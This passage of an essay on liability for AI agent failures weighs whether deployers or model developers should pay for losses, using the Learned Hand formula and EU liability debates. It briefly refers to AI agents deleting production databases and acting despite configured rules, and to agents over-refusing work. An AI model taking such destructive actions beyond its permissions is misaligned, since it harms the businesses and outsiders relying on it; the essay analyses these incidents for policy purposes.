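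Maintainers can ban AI-written code but can hardly enforce the ban. A project that relied on a detector like the one Wang, Yu and colleagues built would reject a lot of human work. Like a ban, a rule that AI-written code must be labeled depends on contributors' honesty, but they have less reason to hide their use of AI if the project accepts it. Making one named person responsible for the code works even if nobody can tell who or what wrote it. Amazon's rule that a senior engineer must approve AI-assisted changes also attaches a name to the code, but neither approach ensures that the person has understood it.

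### Should deployers or developers pay?

The case for holding deployers liable is that they know what they could lose and can protect it. The web shop knows which database holds real orders, decides what the agent can reach and can keep a backup. Kainan and Hershman argue that a model provider can train a safer model but "does not choose the tools, the credentials, or the gate". The ROGUE-AI replications offer some support, since differences between situations explained far more of the variation in harm than differences between models. If developers paid for every lost database, customers would have less reason to keep backups.

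But deployers often have less control than this suggests, as Crane and the Gemini CLI user whose rules weren't enforced found out. Farrag and Saber connect this problem to Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. An agent's situation also includes its harness, which the toolmaker designs and which made a large difference in Qu and colleagues' tests.

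Developers and other suppliers, for their part, can protect many customers with one change. A test from American negligence law, which Judge Learned Hand stated in 1947, helps to compare the options. Someone is careless for leaving out a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the chance of a loss that it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that losing its orders would cost the web shop $100,000, and that a separate token for staging would remove a 1 in 500 chance of this. The token would save the shop an expected $200. Setting it up takes an hour and costs $100, so the shop should do it. Now suppose that the database provider could remove the same risk for 10,000 such shops by spending $200,000, or $20 a shop, on a delay before deletions. Both precautions pass the test, but the provider's costs a fifth as much per shop. If the terms leave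 the whole loss with the customer, the provider has less reason to build the delay.

Some European politicians want the law to supply that reason. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving such rules. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian member Brando Benifei discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies involved.

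The comparison with a charger fits only some failures. An exploding charger is defective in any house, but a command to empty a database table can be correct in staging and disastrous in production. The model developer usually can't tell which database the command will run on. If it had to pay for every mistake, it might make its agents refuse more work or ask for approval so often that users stop reading the prompts.

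It makes sense to hold responsible whoever could most easily have prevented the particular failure with the knowledge they had. A single rule that deployers always pay, or that developers always do, would put many losses on someone who could not have prevented them. A company that gives an agent production access and keeps no backup should bear most of its own loss. A toolmaker should be responsible for a rule that its program lists as active but doesn't enforce, and a hosting company for a token whose permissions it didn't make clear.

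Outsiders such as Hugging Face need a simpler rule, because they can't see how the agent's operator and its suppliers divided the work. They should be able to claim compensation from the operator, who could then recover a share from any supplier whose product failed. The rule would have been easy to apply in Hugging Face's case, since OpenAI was both the operator and the main supplier.
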